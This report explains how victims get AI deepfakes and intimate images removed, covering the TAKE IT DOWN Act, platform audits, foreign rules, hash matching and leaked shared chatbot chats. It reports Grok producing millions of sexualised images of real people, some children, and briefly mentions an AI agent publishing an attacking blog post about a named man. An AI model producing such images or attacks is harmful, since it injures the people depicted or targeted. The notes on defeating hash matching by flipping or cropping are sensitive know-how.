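The U.S. *TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2025) made it a crime to publish intimate images, including AI-made ones, without the subject's consent, and gave platforms a year to set up a removal process. Only the person in the picture, or someone they have authorised, can file a request. The company whose image generator made the fake needs that person's permission to use this process, even if its staff found the copy and can prove where it came from.

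She has to send the platform four things in writing:

- her signature, which can be electronic
- enough information to find the picture, such as the address of the post
- a short statement that she believes in good faith that the picture appeared without her consent, with any relevant details
- a way to contact her

She doesn't need a lawyer or a police report, and she doesn't have to show who made the picture or whether it is real. Once the platform has a valid request, it must remove the picture as soon as possible and within 48 hours. A request that lacks a signature or gives the wrong address doesn't start the 48-hour period. The platform must also make reasonable efforts to find and remove any "known identical copies". A cropped copy isn't identical, so she may have to report each version separately. Perceptual hashes can find altered copies, but the Act doesn't require platforms to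 use them.

The criminal part of the Act covers a fake only if a reasonable person couldn't tell it from a real picture. The removal part doesn't repeat this test, so a less convincing fake may still qualify for removal. The Act uses a 2022 law's definition of "intimate", which covers nudity and sexual acts. A fake picture of a woman in a bikini therefore probably doesn't qualify, even if it is humiliating.

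The removal duty applies to public websites and apps that mainly host what users post, and to sites that regularly publish nonconsensual intimate images. It doesn't apply to email, so if an AI agent had emailed the fake to the woman's colleagues, she couldn't use the Act to make the email company delete it.

### When the platform refuses

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, advises people in *How to report a platform that doesn't take down your intimate images* (2026) to complain to it if a platform hasn't removed the images within 48 hours. The FTC can seek a penalty of up to $53,088 per violation. Its *TAKE IT DOWN Act enforcement starts now* (2026) suggests that platforms give every request a tracking number, which would also help victims prove when the 48 hours began. Victims can't readily sue a platform for missing the deadline because the law gives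 individuals no express right to do so, according to the law firm McCarter & English's *Abusive Images Are Posted on an Online Platform*.

Enforcement began on May 19, 2026. The week before, the agency's chairman wrote to 15 companies, including Meta, TikTok, Reddit and X, to remind them of the deadline (FTC, 2026). A day after the deadline, the FTC (2026) sent warning letters to 12 companies whose "nudify" tools turn photographs of clothed people into fake nudes. The FTC wrote that the companies appeared to be breaking the law because they offered no way to request removal of images on their sites. This suggests that the agency will treat an image generator as a platform if it also displays the results. However, the FTC stated in the letters that it had made no formal finding.

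The agency doesn't appear to have sued a platform under the Act by early December 2026. In October it sued Digital Forensics, a company that sold help to victims of sextortion (blackmail with intimate images). The FTC (2026) accuses the company of misleading customers into believing it would identify the blackmailers and end the attacks, and a federal court has temporarily halted its activities. Victims can easily find paid services before a free form. A review by Rachel Keels, a student at Cornell Tech, found that ads for such services can push platforms' forms down the search results, according to Indicator's *Tech platforms are now required by US law to remove deepfake nudes*.

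Prosecutors have moved faster than the FTC. In June 2026 the Justice Department seized websites that published fake nudes of famous women (TechSpot, 2026, *Justice Department seizes websites that published deepfake nudes of famous women*). In September a court sentenced James Strahler to 15 years in prison, the first sentence in a case under the Act (Cole, 2026, *First ‘Take It Down Act’ Sentencing Puts Man Behind Bars*). His crimes involved real and AI-generated images and threats of violence against many victims. The Act's maximum is two years for an offence against an adult and three for one against a child, so the sentence must also reflect multiple counts or other crimes.

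### Testing whether X responds

Before the Act, a victim on X could report an image either under X's own ban on nonconsensual nudity or under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA), a US law that obliges platforms to remove infringing material promptly. *Reporting Non-Consensual Intimate Media* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) tested both options with the same pictures.

The researchers generated nude images of five invented women and used face recognition and reverse image searches to make sure that none resembled a real person. They posted each image from ten new accounts, for a total of 50 posts. They then reported 25 posts as nonconsensual nudity and 25 as copyright infringement, and monitored the posts for three weeks.

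| | Copyright form | Nudity form |
|---|---|---|
| Pictures removed | 25 of 25 | 0 of 25 |
| Time to removal | 13 to 25 hours, about 20 on average | None removed in 21 days |
| Accounts that posted them | All five temporarily suspended | No action |

All the copies of one woman's picture disappeared within minutes of each other, so X seems to have handled the copyright reports in batches. The 25 reports in each group may therefore represent only five separate decisions. Even then, a split of five out of five against none out of five would happen by chance less than 1% of the time. X may have considered the posts unimportant because they averaged only eight views, but it acted quickly on copyright reports about equally obscure posts.

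Copyright is a poor substitute for a privacy law, though. The copyright normally belongs to the photographer, so a woman whose colleague altered an office photograph may own no rights in it. The form also requires her name and street address, which X passes on to the person who posted the picture. X was also unusually fast. *A Law of One's Own* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), a companion study of copyright notices about intimate images, found that web hosts removed only 4 percent of the reported web addresses within 48 hours. Most complaints about non-commercial images concerned smaller websites, not large platforms.

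The X audit appeared at a conference in October 2026, according to UMSI's *What does it take to get non-consensual nudity removed online*, but it describes X in 2024. X has since added a form for requests under the Act, according to Dallas Express' *Take It Down Act Enforced* (2026). The audit also found that reporting one copy had no effect on a second copy, even on the same account. The Act now requires X to look for known identical copies.

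Newer checks have examined the reporting forms but not what happens after someone submits one. Indicator looked for reporting options on 16 platforms in the week before the deadline and found one on every platform except Apple's App Store. Some were hard to find. Bluesky put its option under "Adult content" and required an account, and Snapchat's app had no option that mentioned deepfakes. *Mapping the Burden*, by Harlan, Jo and Crockett, compared seven large platforms and found that most leave a reported picture visible while they check the complaint.

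It would be hard to repeat the audit with the new form, because it requires a signature from a real person who says she didn't consent. Researchers using invented women or volunteers would have to make a false statement. They could instead use the platforms' own figures. Riana Pfefferkorn, a policy fellow at Stanford, argues in Techdirt's *Hey Platforms* that companies should add requests under the Act to their transparency reports. Those figures would be most useful if they included the number of requests, the time each took and the number of removals the platform later reversed.

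Getting content removed is harder on sites devoted to this material than on X. *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks* (2026) describes one such site that appears to honour no removal requests and another that generally seems to comply. The message board 4chan accepts requests, but its posts disappear within days, so a request will probably arrive too late to matter.

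### Deadlines in the EU, the UK and India

| | Who can complain, and about what | Deadline | After a refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| US, Take It Down Act | The person shown, about intimate images | 48 hours | Complaint to the FTC |
| EU, Digital Services Act | Anyone, about anything illegal | None fixed, but the decision must be timely | Appeal to the platform, then to an independent dispute body; courts |
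| UK, Online Safety Act | Users and people affected, about illegal content | None fixed in the original Act, which says "swiftly" | Complaint to the platform; the regulator can fine it |
| India, IT Rules | The person shown, about intimate or faked images | 2 hours | Appeal to a government committee |

The EU's Digital Services Act covers far more content than the US law but sets no deadline in hours. It also has safeguards that the US law lacks. A platform must tell the complainant what it decided, give its reasons to the user whose post it removes, and hear appeals from both. It may also have to suspend people who repeatedly file baseless complaints.

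Because the EU law covers anything illegal, complainants need to know more about the law. *AI at the Front Lines of Platform Governance* (2026) reproduces Facebook's form for users in Germany. In the form, Facebook asks which country's law the post breaks and suggests consulting a lawyer. It sends defamation and privacy complaints to separate forms and lists offences by their section of the German criminal code.

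Organisations that EU countries certify as "trusted flaggers" can help, since platforms must give their reports priority. In interviews for *There is literally zero funding* (2026), one flagger reported a very high success rate but said that copyright cases were more clear-cut than political content. Another found platforms slow to remove accounts that exist to link to illegal material elsewhere. This delay is a serious problem for intimate images, because a link on a large platform can send people to a site that ignores complaints.

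The UK regulates how well a platform's whole system works. Its regulator, Ofcom, doesn't settle individual disputes, but it can demand data from a platform and fine it. X now has to send Ofcom quarterly reports on how it handles complaints about suspected hate and terrorist posts. After the first report in October 2026, Ofcom remained concerned even though X had become faster, according to The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026). In February 2026 the government announced that it would introduce a 48-hour limit for intimate images. In September Ofcom (2026) warned companies that they had only weeks left to introduce measures to stop illegal intimate images and deepfakes from spreading.

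India has the shortest deadlines. In February 2026 it cut the time platforms have to act on a complaint about an intimate image from 24 hours to two, and the time they have to obey a government or court order from 36 hours to three. Its intimate-image rule also covers partial nudity and digitally altered pictures that impersonate someone, so it would probably apply to the bikini picture that the US Act does not cover.

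The fast procedures don't cover most false statements. Scott Shambaugh could not have used the Take It Down Act against the blog post in which an AI agent attacked him, because the post contained no intimate image. Another US law, Section 230, generally protects platforms from liability for what their users write, so threatening to sue one for defamation has little effect. In the EU he could report the post if it broke a country's defamation law, but a moderator would have to judge whether the claims were false and damaging, which is much harder than recognising an intimate image.

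Many dangerous falsehoods aren't illegal. If a chatbot invents a drug dose and a user reposts it in good faith, there may be no offence to report in any of these places. The only option left is to argue that the post breaks the platform's own rules, and the 2024 audit shows that such rules can be ineffective.

### The Grok images

In late December 2025, users on X began replying to other people's photographs by asking Grok to put the subject in a bikini or otherwise undress them. Grok posted the results publicly. Some of the subjects were children. Elon Musk promoted the trend by asking Grok to put his own head on a picture of the actor Ben Affleck in a bikini, and called the result "perfect", as Techdirt recounts.

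The two estimates of how many images were sexualised differ partly because they cover different lengths of time. The New York Times estimated 1.8 million over nine days, at least 41 percent of Grok's posts, according to The Decoder. The Center for Countering Digital Hate estimated three million over 11 days. The Center's daily average of about 273,000 is still more than a third higher than the Times's 200,000. By either estimate, Grok produced more sexualised images in a few days than entire collections on other deepfake websites contain.

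No complaints system could have kept up with three million images. At five minutes per request, reporting them all would have taken 250,000 hours, and victims would have had to find the images first. X also had no duty to meet the Act's 48-hour deadline in January, because that requirement didn't apply until May.

X's first public response, early in January, was to warn users that prompting Grok to make illegal content would carry the same consequences as uploading it, according to Indonesia Tribune's *Ofcom Investigates Elon Musk's X Over Grok AI Sexual Deepfakes* (2026). X didn't restrict the feature until January 9. It blocked certain prompts only in some countries. Just Security calls these country-level blocks obviously inadequate, because users can disguise their location, and a picture made legally in one country can reach the victim's country within minutes.

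Some of the earlier images stayed online after these restrictions, and 35 US state and territorial attorneys general told xAI to delete them and stop making new ones. They also asked for a setting that would let people decide whether Grok may alter their content. McCarter & English list this demand among the official responses, along with temporary blocks on Grok in Indonesia and Malaysia and a police search of X's Paris offices. Such a setting could have prevented many of the images, since users often made them by replying to the victim's post, but it wouldn't protect someone whose photograph a stranger uploads.

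Ofcom opened an investigation of X in January 2026. It can fine the company up to 10 percent of its worldwide revenue or £18 million, whichever is greater. Ofcom (2026) published another update on the case in October.

In the US, victims are suing xAI for producing the images, and police have arrested several users for making child sexual abuse material with Grok, in some cases because X reported them. Techdirt reported in July 2026 that xAI had also sued a user over such material, which fits xAI's position that the person who writes the prompt is responsible. Just Security rejects that position, arguing that a system that makes illegal images after a trivial request is itself a cause of the harm.

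Later that month, xAI sued to block a Minnesota law that bans nudification technology. Masnick, who has no sympathy for Grok's undressing feature, thinks the company has a good case because the law is so broad that it probably violates the right to free speech. If he is right, a ban this broad could leave victims relying on removal requests again.

### The dispute over short deadlines

Miers (2025), in *A Takedown of the Take It Down Act*, accepts that nonconsensual intimate images do serious harm but calls the Act "a weapon of mass censorship". Pfefferkorn told Indicator that the Act's short deadline, large fines and immunity for mistaken removals together encourage platforms to "shoot first, ask questions never". She worries most about trans people, sex workers whose pictures are consensual, and political speech. President Trump gave critics an example when he told Congress he would use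 the bill for himself too, saying that nobody is treated worse online.

The text of the Act supports part of this criticism. A platform that removes lawful material in good faith is safe from lawsuits over the removal, but one that leaves up an unlawful image risks a fine. The Act gives the person who posted the material no right to appeal and sets no penalty for a false request.

A platform would delete more lawful posts if it thought a fine was more likely. Suppose a disputed post is worth one dollar to the platform, and the FTC always imposes the full $53,088 fine for wrongly refusing a request. The platform would save money by deleting the post unless it was almost certain that the request was false. If the FTC instead penalised only one wrongful refusal in 10,000, the expected fine would drop to about $5.31, and deletion would save money only if the request had at least about a 19 percent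 chance of being valid. Weak enforcement would therefore reduce wrongful deletions, but it would also leave more victims without help. Pfefferkorn expects enforcement to be uneven, with platforms close to the administration, particularly X, facing few consequences.

One argument for a deadline is that without one, X left reported nude images up for three weeks in the 2024 audit. Li and colleagues cite research suggesting that attention to online content peaks within 30 hours, so even a platform that meets the 48-hour limit may act after most viewers have seen the picture. Pfefferkorn herself sees a benefit for victims, who often fear that an employer or a new partner will look them up and find the images. But she also points out that victims have to report the images, and that a generator can make new ones faster than they can report them.

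The audit also contains evidence for the critics. The researchers filed their copyright claims in the names of invented women with randomly generated addresses, and X accepted all 25 and suspended the accounts. A malicious person could have done the same to a rival's lawful photographs. The threat of legal liability made X respond quickly, but X apparently didn't check who was complaining.

Harlan and colleagues propose removing a reported image first and checking the complaint afterwards. For intimate images this seems the better default, because a wrongly removed picture can be restored in a few days, but a victim's exposure to strangers can't be undone. However, a sex worker can lose income in those days, and a false report about a news photograph could hide it during the week when it matters. To limit these harms, the platform would have to tell the poster about the complaint, finish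 its check by a fixed date and restore the picture if the claim fails, but the Take It Down Act requires none of these steps.

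## Blocking re-uploads and estimating what fast removal prevents

After taking down a picture, a platform can block re-uploads by keeping the picture's perceptual hash and comparing every new upload against it. AI providers use the same kind of hash to trace a picture to its source, but to block re-uploads a platform only has to recognise pictures it has already removed.

### How PDQ recognises a copy

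PDQ is a popular perceptual hash from Facebook, and its code is public. It reduces a picture to 256 bits in three steps:

1. The software shrinks the picture to a small grid of brightness values by averaging neighbouring areas.
2. A calculation called a discrete cosine transform describes the grid as a mixture of wave patterns, from broad bands of light and dark to narrower stripes. The software keeps the strengths of 256 of the broader patterns.
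3. It compares each strength with the median and writes 1 if the strength is higher and 0 if it isn't.

Compressing or resizing a picture mostly alters fine detail, which the first step has already discarded, so few bits change. The software compares two pictures by counting the bits that differ, a count called the Hamming distance. PDQ's documentation, as quoted on the software package directory pkg.go.dev, recommends treating two pictures as a match if they differ in 31 bits or fewer.

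That threshold looks extremely safe if each bit is modeled as a coin toss. Two unrelated pictures would then differ in 128 bits on average, with a standard deviation of √(256 × ½ × ½) = 8, so a distance of 31 would be about 12 standard deviations below the average. The chance of a false match between two pictures would be roughly one in 10³⁷, so no platform would ever see one.

Real photographs fit the model on average but not at the extremes. McKeown and Buchanan (2023), in *Hamming distributions of popular perceptual hashing techniques*, compared about 50 million random pairs from a collection of a million Flickr photographs. The average distance was 128 bits, with a standard deviation of 8.2, but the closest pair differed in only 10 bits. That pair may have been two shots of the same scene, since the researchers had removed only exact duplicates. Many photographs also share features, such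 as a bright sky above dark ground, so their hash bits aren't independent. Nearly blank pictures are a particular problem, and PDQ gives each picture a quality score so that platforms can discard hashes of pictures with too little detail.

Rare errors add up on a large platform. A platform that compares 100 million uploads a day with two million stored hashes makes 200 trillion comparisons daily. At one false match per trillion comparisons, it would flag 200 unrelated pictures every day.

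### Edits and new fakes that escape the match

Flipping a picture left to right hardly changes it for a viewer, but it changes about half the bits in its PDQ hash, because it reverses every second column of wave patterns. The flipped copy's hash is then as different from the original's as an unrelated picture's would be. *Beyond Hamming Distance* (McKeown, 2025) showed that a different way of comparing the hashes solves this problem. A platform could also hash both the upload and a flipped copy of it.

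Cropping is harder to handle because people can crop a picture in endless ways. Trimming 5 percent from each side removes 19 percent of the area, and the rest shifts and stretches to fill the frame, which changes the wave patterns. McKeown lists cropping, rotation and added borders among the edits that can cause problems for some hashes. A looser threshold would catch more of these copies but also produce more false matches. Once someone reports a cropped copy, the platform can add its hash to the list and block further uploads of that version.

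Hash matching does not catch a newly generated fake. If the man in the invented case gives the generator the same photograph and request, he may get a picture with a different pose and background. Its hash would be no closer to the first fake's than an unrelated photograph's would be, so the platform would have to wait for a new complaint. Only the provider can prevent the new fake from being generated, by refusing the request.

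A fake that reuses an existing picture can cause the opposite problem. If he pastes his colleague's face onto a professional model's nude photograph, most of the picture stays the same. The fake may then match the lawful original, and blocking the fake could block the original too.

### Sharing hashes without sharing pictures

A platform's own hash list protects only that platform, but two free services share hashes across companies. The British charity SWGfL runs StopNCII (NCII stands for "non-consensual intimate images") for adults. The National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC) runs Take It Down for people who were under 18 in the picture. Take It Down is older than the US Take It Down Act and separate from it.

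Both work in much the same way. The woman selects the fake on her phone, and the website computes its hash on the device. According to StopNCII's home page, *Stop Non-Consensual Intimate Image Abuse*, only the hash leaves her device. The service sends the hash to the participating companies, which compare it with pictures on their platforms. SWGfL explains that a match goes to the company's moderators, who remove the picture if it breaks the company's rules.

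| | StopNCII | Take It Down |
|---|---|---|
| Who can use it | Adults who were 18 or over in the picture | Anyone who was under 18 in the picture |
| Latest figures | 2 million images and over 785,000 cases by November 2025 | Over 130,000 submissions in 2025, covering 273,000 images and videos |
| Companies taking part | Meta, Aylo (owner of Pornhub), Bluesky and F2F.com, among others | Facebook, Instagram, Yubo, Pornhub and OnlyFans from the launch in 2023, among others |

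The StopNCII figures come from UK Safer Internet Centre's *StopNCII.org Being Used to Protect 2,000,000 Images Online* (2025), which also reports that the number of images had risen 97 percent in a year. NCMEC's *2025 CyberTipline Report* gives the numbers for Take It Down, and Fox Business' *Facebook, Instagram backing new 'Take It Down' platform for minors* names that service's first members. These figures count submissions, not blocked uploads, so they measure demand for the services but not how well they work. Take It Down can't tell users whether a company found their pictures, because users submit them anonymously.

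Keeping the picture on the victim's phone protects her, but it also prevents the service from checking what the hash represents. A politician could submit the hash of an embarrassing news photograph. Ofcom's *Draft amendments to Illegal content Codes of Practice for user-to-user services* (2026) therefore asks platforms to review the first picture that matches an unverified hash. They may remove later matches automatically if they have enough confidence in the technology. In contrast, NCMEC's analysts look at each file at least three times before they add its hash to their separate list of known child abuse material. By the end of 2025, NCMEC was sharing 12.1 million hashes from this list with 78 companies.

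The service also can't update a hash if it doesn't have the picture. Companies have used incompatible hash formats for video. Tech Coalition's *Building bridges between hash systems to combat CSAM* describes how NCMEC and the nonprofit Thorn rehashed more than 220,000 known abuse videos for Google's and Meta's systems, which they could do because they had access to the videos. If a better image hash replaced PDQ, StopNCII would have to ask victims to submit their pictures again.

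The system was designed for photographs that people took themselves, and it works less well for AI fakes. StopNCII accepts fakes but requires the victim to have a copy, but she may know of the picture only from a friend's description. Take It Down tells young people to submit from the device that took the picture and not to download a picture in order to submit it. A girl whose classmate made a fake of her on his own phone can't follow those instructions. NCMEC directs people without access to the original device to its CyberTipline.

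### Where shared hashes don't reach

A shared hash has no effect on a site that doesn't use it. Mortimer's *Revenge Porn Helpline Annual Report 2025* lists general pornography sites as the most common place where people had shared intimate images of the British helpline's clients, at 26.8 percent. Private channels such as email, WhatsApp and direct messages made up 19.6 percent. The true share for private channels is probably higher, because victims often don't know what strangers send each other.

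The helpline still gets most images removed by asking hosts to take them down. In 2025 it reported 20,841 images for clients who came to it that year. Hosts have removed over 94 percent of all the images it reported in 2025, which include some from older cases. According to Mortimer, the platforms that refuse are mostly overseas, and they are also the least likely to join a voluntary scheme.

Hash matching on a company's servers can't work on encrypted messages, because the company can't see the pictures. NCMEC says Take It Down has this limit. Ofcom's code covers only content that users communicate publicly, so it doesn't apply to screenshots shared in private groups. Extending hash matching to those groups would mean scanning everyone's private messages, and on encrypted services the scan would have to run on people's phones.

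Britain has made hash matching close to compulsory for public content. From September 30, 2026, Ofcom expected platforms to use it or prove that they limit intimate image abuse equally well by other means. The code covers large services at medium risk of such abuse, and services at high risk if they are mainly pornographic, store or share files, or have more than 700,000 monthly UK users. A small forum with no pornographic focus could fall outside these groups.

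Victims also can't submit pictures they have never seen, but platforms may already have removed those pictures. According to SWGfL, Meta's head of women's safety said in November 2025 that the company would soon use StopNCII to share hashes of intimate images it had removed. Britain's new Crime and Policing Act requires companies to hash such images and share the hashes across the industry. Mortimer expects these measures to reduce the harm from repeated sharing. They would help most with images that one large platform has found and another has not.

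### How many views a fast removal prevents

Most posts get the bulk of their attention early. Suppose the rate at which people view a post halves every *h* hours. After *h* hours it has received half of all the views it will ever get, and after 2*h* hours three quarters. Removing it at time *t* therefore prevents this share of its views:

Share prevented = 2^(−t/h)

The best available figure for *h* comes from a study of Facebook posts. *Understanding the (In)Effectiveness of Content Moderation* (Goldstein, Edelson and colleagues, 2023) examined more than two million posts from the US news ecosystem and found that 90 percent of engagement came within 30 hours. If engagement fades exponentially, that implies a half-life of about nine hours. The table compares this with assumed values for a platform where engagement fades much faster and one where it fades more slowly.

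| Removal after | Half-life 24 minutes (assumed) | Half-life 9 hours (from Facebook data) | Half-life 24 hours (assumed) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 18% | 93% | 97% |
| 3 hours | Under 1% | 79% | 92% |
| 24 hours | Almost none | 16% | 50% |
| 48 hours | Almost none | 3% | 25% |

On these Facebook figures, a platform that took the full 48 hours US law allows would prevent only about 3 percent of a post's views. But the Facebook data measure likes, comments and shares, and people may keep viewing a post after they stop reacting to it. A nude on a pornography site may also have a far longer half-life than a news post, because visitors find it by searching. NCMEC describes images of one child's abuse that have circulated for 20 years and appeared more than 1.4 million times in submissions to it. Even late removal of such material can prevent most of its future views.

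Before the attack on the US Capitol in January 2021, Facebook's removals prevented 21 percent of the engagement that Goldstein and colleagues predicted the posts would otherwise have had. This is more than the 48-hour figure, but the removals still came too late for most viewers. Under the formula, removing every post after about 20 hours would have prevented the same share. Nearly a week after the attack, Facebook began removing older posts, which prevented less than 1 percent of their predicted engagement.

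### Why a 24-hour limit can still help

Schneider and Rizoiu (2023) were more hopeful in *The effectiveness of moderating harmful online content*. They found that removal within 24 hours could still reduce the harm from the most harmful posts, even on a platform as fast as Twitter. They modeled sharing as a self-exciting point process, in which each share makes further shares more likely for a while.

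In a simple model, each share leads to *n* more on average, where *n* is below 1, and the response to any single share fades with half-life *h*. The whole chain of shares then fades with a half-life of h/(1 − n). If *h* is 24 minutes and *n* is 0.5, the chain has a half-life of 48 minutes, and removal after a day prevents almost none of the shares. If *n* is 0.98, the half-life is 20 hours, and removal after a day prevents about 44 percent of them.

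The two studies are therefore compatible. Goldstein and colleagues measured what Facebook's removals prevented across a large set of news posts, most of which faded quickly. Schneider and Rizoiu's hopeful result concerns posts that keep spreading, and it supports sending moderators first to posts people are still sharing. However, an intimate image seen by 50 people can do terrible damage if they are the victim's colleagues.

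In *Audit of takedown delays across social media reveals failure to reduce exposure*, Truong, Kim and colleagues (2025) simulated removal at different speeds on a network of about 10,000 accounts, modelled on Twitter. When removal took less than nine hours on average, illegal content fell by 95 to 100 percent compared with no removal. When it took one day on average, views of illegal content fell by only about 60 percent, and when it took more than 46 days, removal barely changed how much was in circulation.

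The formula gives only 16 percent for removal after a day, partly because it assumes that every post stays up for exactly 24 hours. In the simulation, one day is an average, so moderators remove many posts much sooner. If the formula allows for this variation and uses a half-life of nine hours, its result rises to 1/(1 + 24 × ln 2/9), or about 35 percent. Much of the remaining gap probably comes from resharing. When the simulated platform removes a post, it also deletes every reshare, which stops the post from spreading further.

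Real delays were much longer than a day. Truong and colleagues used the EU's database of moderation decisions from 2024 to estimate how long illegal content stayed online. The average was about 6 days on TikTok, 31 on Facebook, 87 on Instagram, 136 on Snapchat and 286 on YouTube. These estimates are optimistic because the fitted curve gives little weight to the longest delays. They also depend on platforms' own reports, and the researchers left out X because its data looked suspicious.

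Platforms report a median reaction time of under 24 hours once somebody notifies them, so much of the delay seems to come before anyone complains. Hash matching can shorten that period because it detects known images as users upload them, while a deadline that starts with the complaint can't.

### One re-upload restarts the clock

Repeat uploads are common, at least for child abuse material. Companies sent NCMEC 29.4 million images and 26.3 million videos in 2025. Only 48 percent of the images and 28 percent of the videos were unique.

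On a platform with a nine-hour half-life, a picture that would get 10,000 views if left up gets about 2,060 if moderators remove it after three hours. If someone uploads it again, the new post starts with a fresh audience and gets another 2,060 views before moderators remove it, again after three hours. After five uploads the total is about 10,300 views, more than the first post would have received if left up.

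The total number of views is roughly

Views = V × (1 − 2^(−t/h)) × (1 + r(1 − c))

where *V* is the number of views each post would get without removal, *r* is the number of attempted re-uploads and *c* is the share of them that hash matching blocks. With 20 attempts, the results are:

| Removal time for posts that get through | No hash matching | Matching blocks 90% of re-uploads |
|---|---|---|
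| 3 hours | 43,200 views | 6,200 views |
| 48 hours | 204,700 views | 29,200 views |

In this example, a slow platform with hash matching exposes the victim to fewer viewers than a fast one without it. The result depends heavily on the assumption that matching blocks 90 percent of re-uploads. If matching blocked only half of them, the slow platform would allow about 107,200 views, more than twice as many as the fast one. A determined uploader could cause this by cropping the picture differently each time.

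## Search results, archives and screenshots that outlive deletion

Blocking re-uploads doesn't affect the copies that search engines and web archives make automatically. If the forum in the invented case deletes the fake nude, the search engine will detect the deletion the next time it crawls the forum, but the archive is designed to keep old pages.

### Deleting, de-indexing and excluding

Removing a page, its search result and its archived copy takes three separate requests, and different people are entitled to make them. The table uses the rules of Google and the Wayback Machine, the Internet Archive's public web archive.

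| Operation | Who can request it | How long it lasts | What it leaves in place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deleting the page | Whoever controls the site or account | Until someone posts the material again | Archived copies, and the search result until the next crawl |
| Removing it from Google's results | The site's owner; anyone, if the page has already gone or changed | About six months for an owner's block, unless the owner takes a further step | The page, other search engines and archives |
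| Excluding it from the Wayback Machine | Mainly whoever controlled the site or account; people shown in intimate images have their own procedure | No stated limit | The original page and any copies people downloaded |

According to Google's *Removals and SafeSearch reports tool*, site owners can ask Google to hide a page from search results. Google usually processes a request within a day but may refuse it. If it accepts, it hides the page for six months but can keep visiting it, so the page can reappear when the block ends. To prevent that, the owner has to delete the page, put it behind a password or add a noindex instruction, which asks search engines not to list it. A request covers either one exact address or all addresses that begin the same way. Forum software often gives a single post several addresses, so a request for only one of them leaves the others in the results.

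The woman can't use this tool because she doesn't own the forum. Once the forum has deleted the page, she can use another Google tool, Refresh Outdated Content, which is open to anyone. Google rejects the request if the page is still there. If the forum refuses to delete the picture, she has to use Google's separate procedure for content on other people's sites. Bing and other search engines will go on listing the page until she deals with them too.

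Search engines also store parts of a page. As late as April 2024, Google told site owners that a removal would clear the "cached copy", a saved version of the whole page. The current instructions mention only the snippet, the few lines of text under a search result. If an owner edits a page and has the snippet cleared, the page can still come up in searches for the deleted words until Google next visits it. Google gives no fixed time for that visit.

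Internet Archive's *How do I request to remove something from archive.org?* asks people who want pages removed from the Wayback Machine for the URLs, the period to exclude, and the dates when they controlled the site or account. Staff review each request but don't guarantee an outcome. According to Internet Archive's *Wayback Machine Exclusion Request*, control means having registered the domain, the hosting account or the user account that posted the material. A page usually doesn't qualify just because it mentions someone's name.

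The woman controls none of these, but she can use the procedure in Internet Archive's *How do I request removal of intimate images of me*. It requires essentially the same four things as a request under the US Take It Down Act, but removal is at the Archive's discretion. These pages describe closing material to visitors or removing it, so a requester who wants the stored file destroyed should say so explicitly.

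### ChatGPT's shared conversations

In 2025 and 2026, thousands of people found that chatbot conversations they had shared by link were appearing in Google searches. No model misbehaved in these incidents, but they are still the best available tests of the three operations, because reporters checked the live pages, the search results and the archive separately.

ChatGPT users can share a conversation through a public link. For a time, OpenAI also offered an optional setting that let search engines find the shared copy. It withdrew the setting at the end of July 2025, after press coverage, and called it a short-lived experiment. Windows Central's *ChatGPT chats won't show up on Google anymore* (2025) quotes archived versions of OpenAI's help page. In April, the page told users that shared links were not designed to appear in public search results, but that sentence later disappeared.

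OpenAI quickly had nearly 50,000 ChatGPT conversations removed from Google's index in early August, according to Digital Digging's *ChatGPT Confessions gone?* (2025). 404 Media's *Nearly 100,000 ChatGPT Conversations Were Searchable on Google* reported that one researcher had already copied almost twice as many, so the number at risk was probably larger.

Digital Digging and the Belgian researcher Nicolas Deleur found 110,000 ChatGPT conversations in the Wayback Machine, where anyone with the address could read them in full. Mark Graham, the Wayback Machine's director, said that OpenAI had not asked the Internet Archive to exclude them and that the Archive would probably agree if it did. OpenAI could have made that request on the same day as its request to Google. According to the AI Incident Database's *Reported Public Exposure of Over 100,000 LLM Conversations via Share Links* (2025), the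 Archive had held many of the chats since at least June 2024, more than a year before the press noticed.

Chatbot companies make the links to shared chats long and random so that nobody can guess them, but that protection ends when an archive publishes a list of them. In *I scraped every public LLM chat so you didn't have to*, security researcher julian-b (2025) describes downloading the Archive's list of shared links for six chatbots and then requesting the conversations from the companies' own sites. He collected 143,142 links that still worked. 404 Media's *More than 130,000 Claude, Grok, ChatGPT, and Other LLM Chats Readable* gives a rounder figure. The chats contained what looked like working access keys for cloud services, and those from Claude displayed the full name of the person who had shared them.

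Grok's shared chats leaked on a larger scale the same month. *Thousands of private user conversations with Elon Musk's Grok AI chatbot* (Nolan, 2025) reported that search engines had indexed more than 370,000 of them. Grok's share button did not warn users that their chats could become public, and two users whom Forbes contacted did not know that theirs were public.

### What became of the archived copies

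The Wayback Machine eventually blocked access to its archived ChatGPT pages. In *Fetching websites from the Wayback Machine*, the cybersecurity reporter Hakan describes getting a list of 101,464 archived pages and downloading more than 10,000 of them with a script over about three days. When he tried to download the rest a few days later, the Archive refused every request, and the command that had produced the list no longer returned anything useful.

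Hakan published a follow-up, *The Curious Case of ChatGPT-share* (Hakan, 2025), on December 12, 2025, so the exclusion took place within the four months after Graham's statement. He doesn't report who asked for it. At the time of the follow-up, he still had about 15,000 of the pages on his own machine.

A much larger set remains public. *ShareChat* (Yan, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) used the Wayback Machine's listings to find shared links from five chatbots, opened each page with an automated browser, and released 142,808 conversations as a research dataset, 102,740 of them from ChatGPT. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) downloaded a version of the dataset on August 1, 2026, at least seven months after the Archive had closed its copies. That version contained 94,086 ChatGPT conversations.

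The dataset is less dangerous than the archive was. Yan and colleagues used software to remove names, phone numbers, email addresses and similar details, had a language model audit the result, and forbid anyone to use the data to identify people. But someone who describes an unusual illness in a small town may be recognisable without a name. As the researchers point out, users created the links voluntarily, but many seem to have meant the link for one friend, and turning it off now has no effect on the dataset.

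Hakan's first search pattern found only 20,903 of the 101,464 pages because he had written it slightly wrong. A cleanup team that made the same mistake could have had every page on its list removed and reported complete success with about four fifths of the copies still in place. Asking for the exclusion of every address that begins with "chatgpt.com/share", as Graham had suggested, avoids the need for a list, but it also removes conversations that people wanted to keep public.

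### Claude's shared conversations

In late July 2026, Reddit users discovered that a simple Google search returned shared conversations with Claude. TechSpot's *Hundreds of shared Claude chats, including resumes and health details, showed up* put the number at 200 or more. By July 27, the search no longer worked on Google. Nolan (2026), in *A trove of users' seemingly private conversations with Anthropic's Claude AI chatbot*, found that many of the links still opened for anyone who had them.

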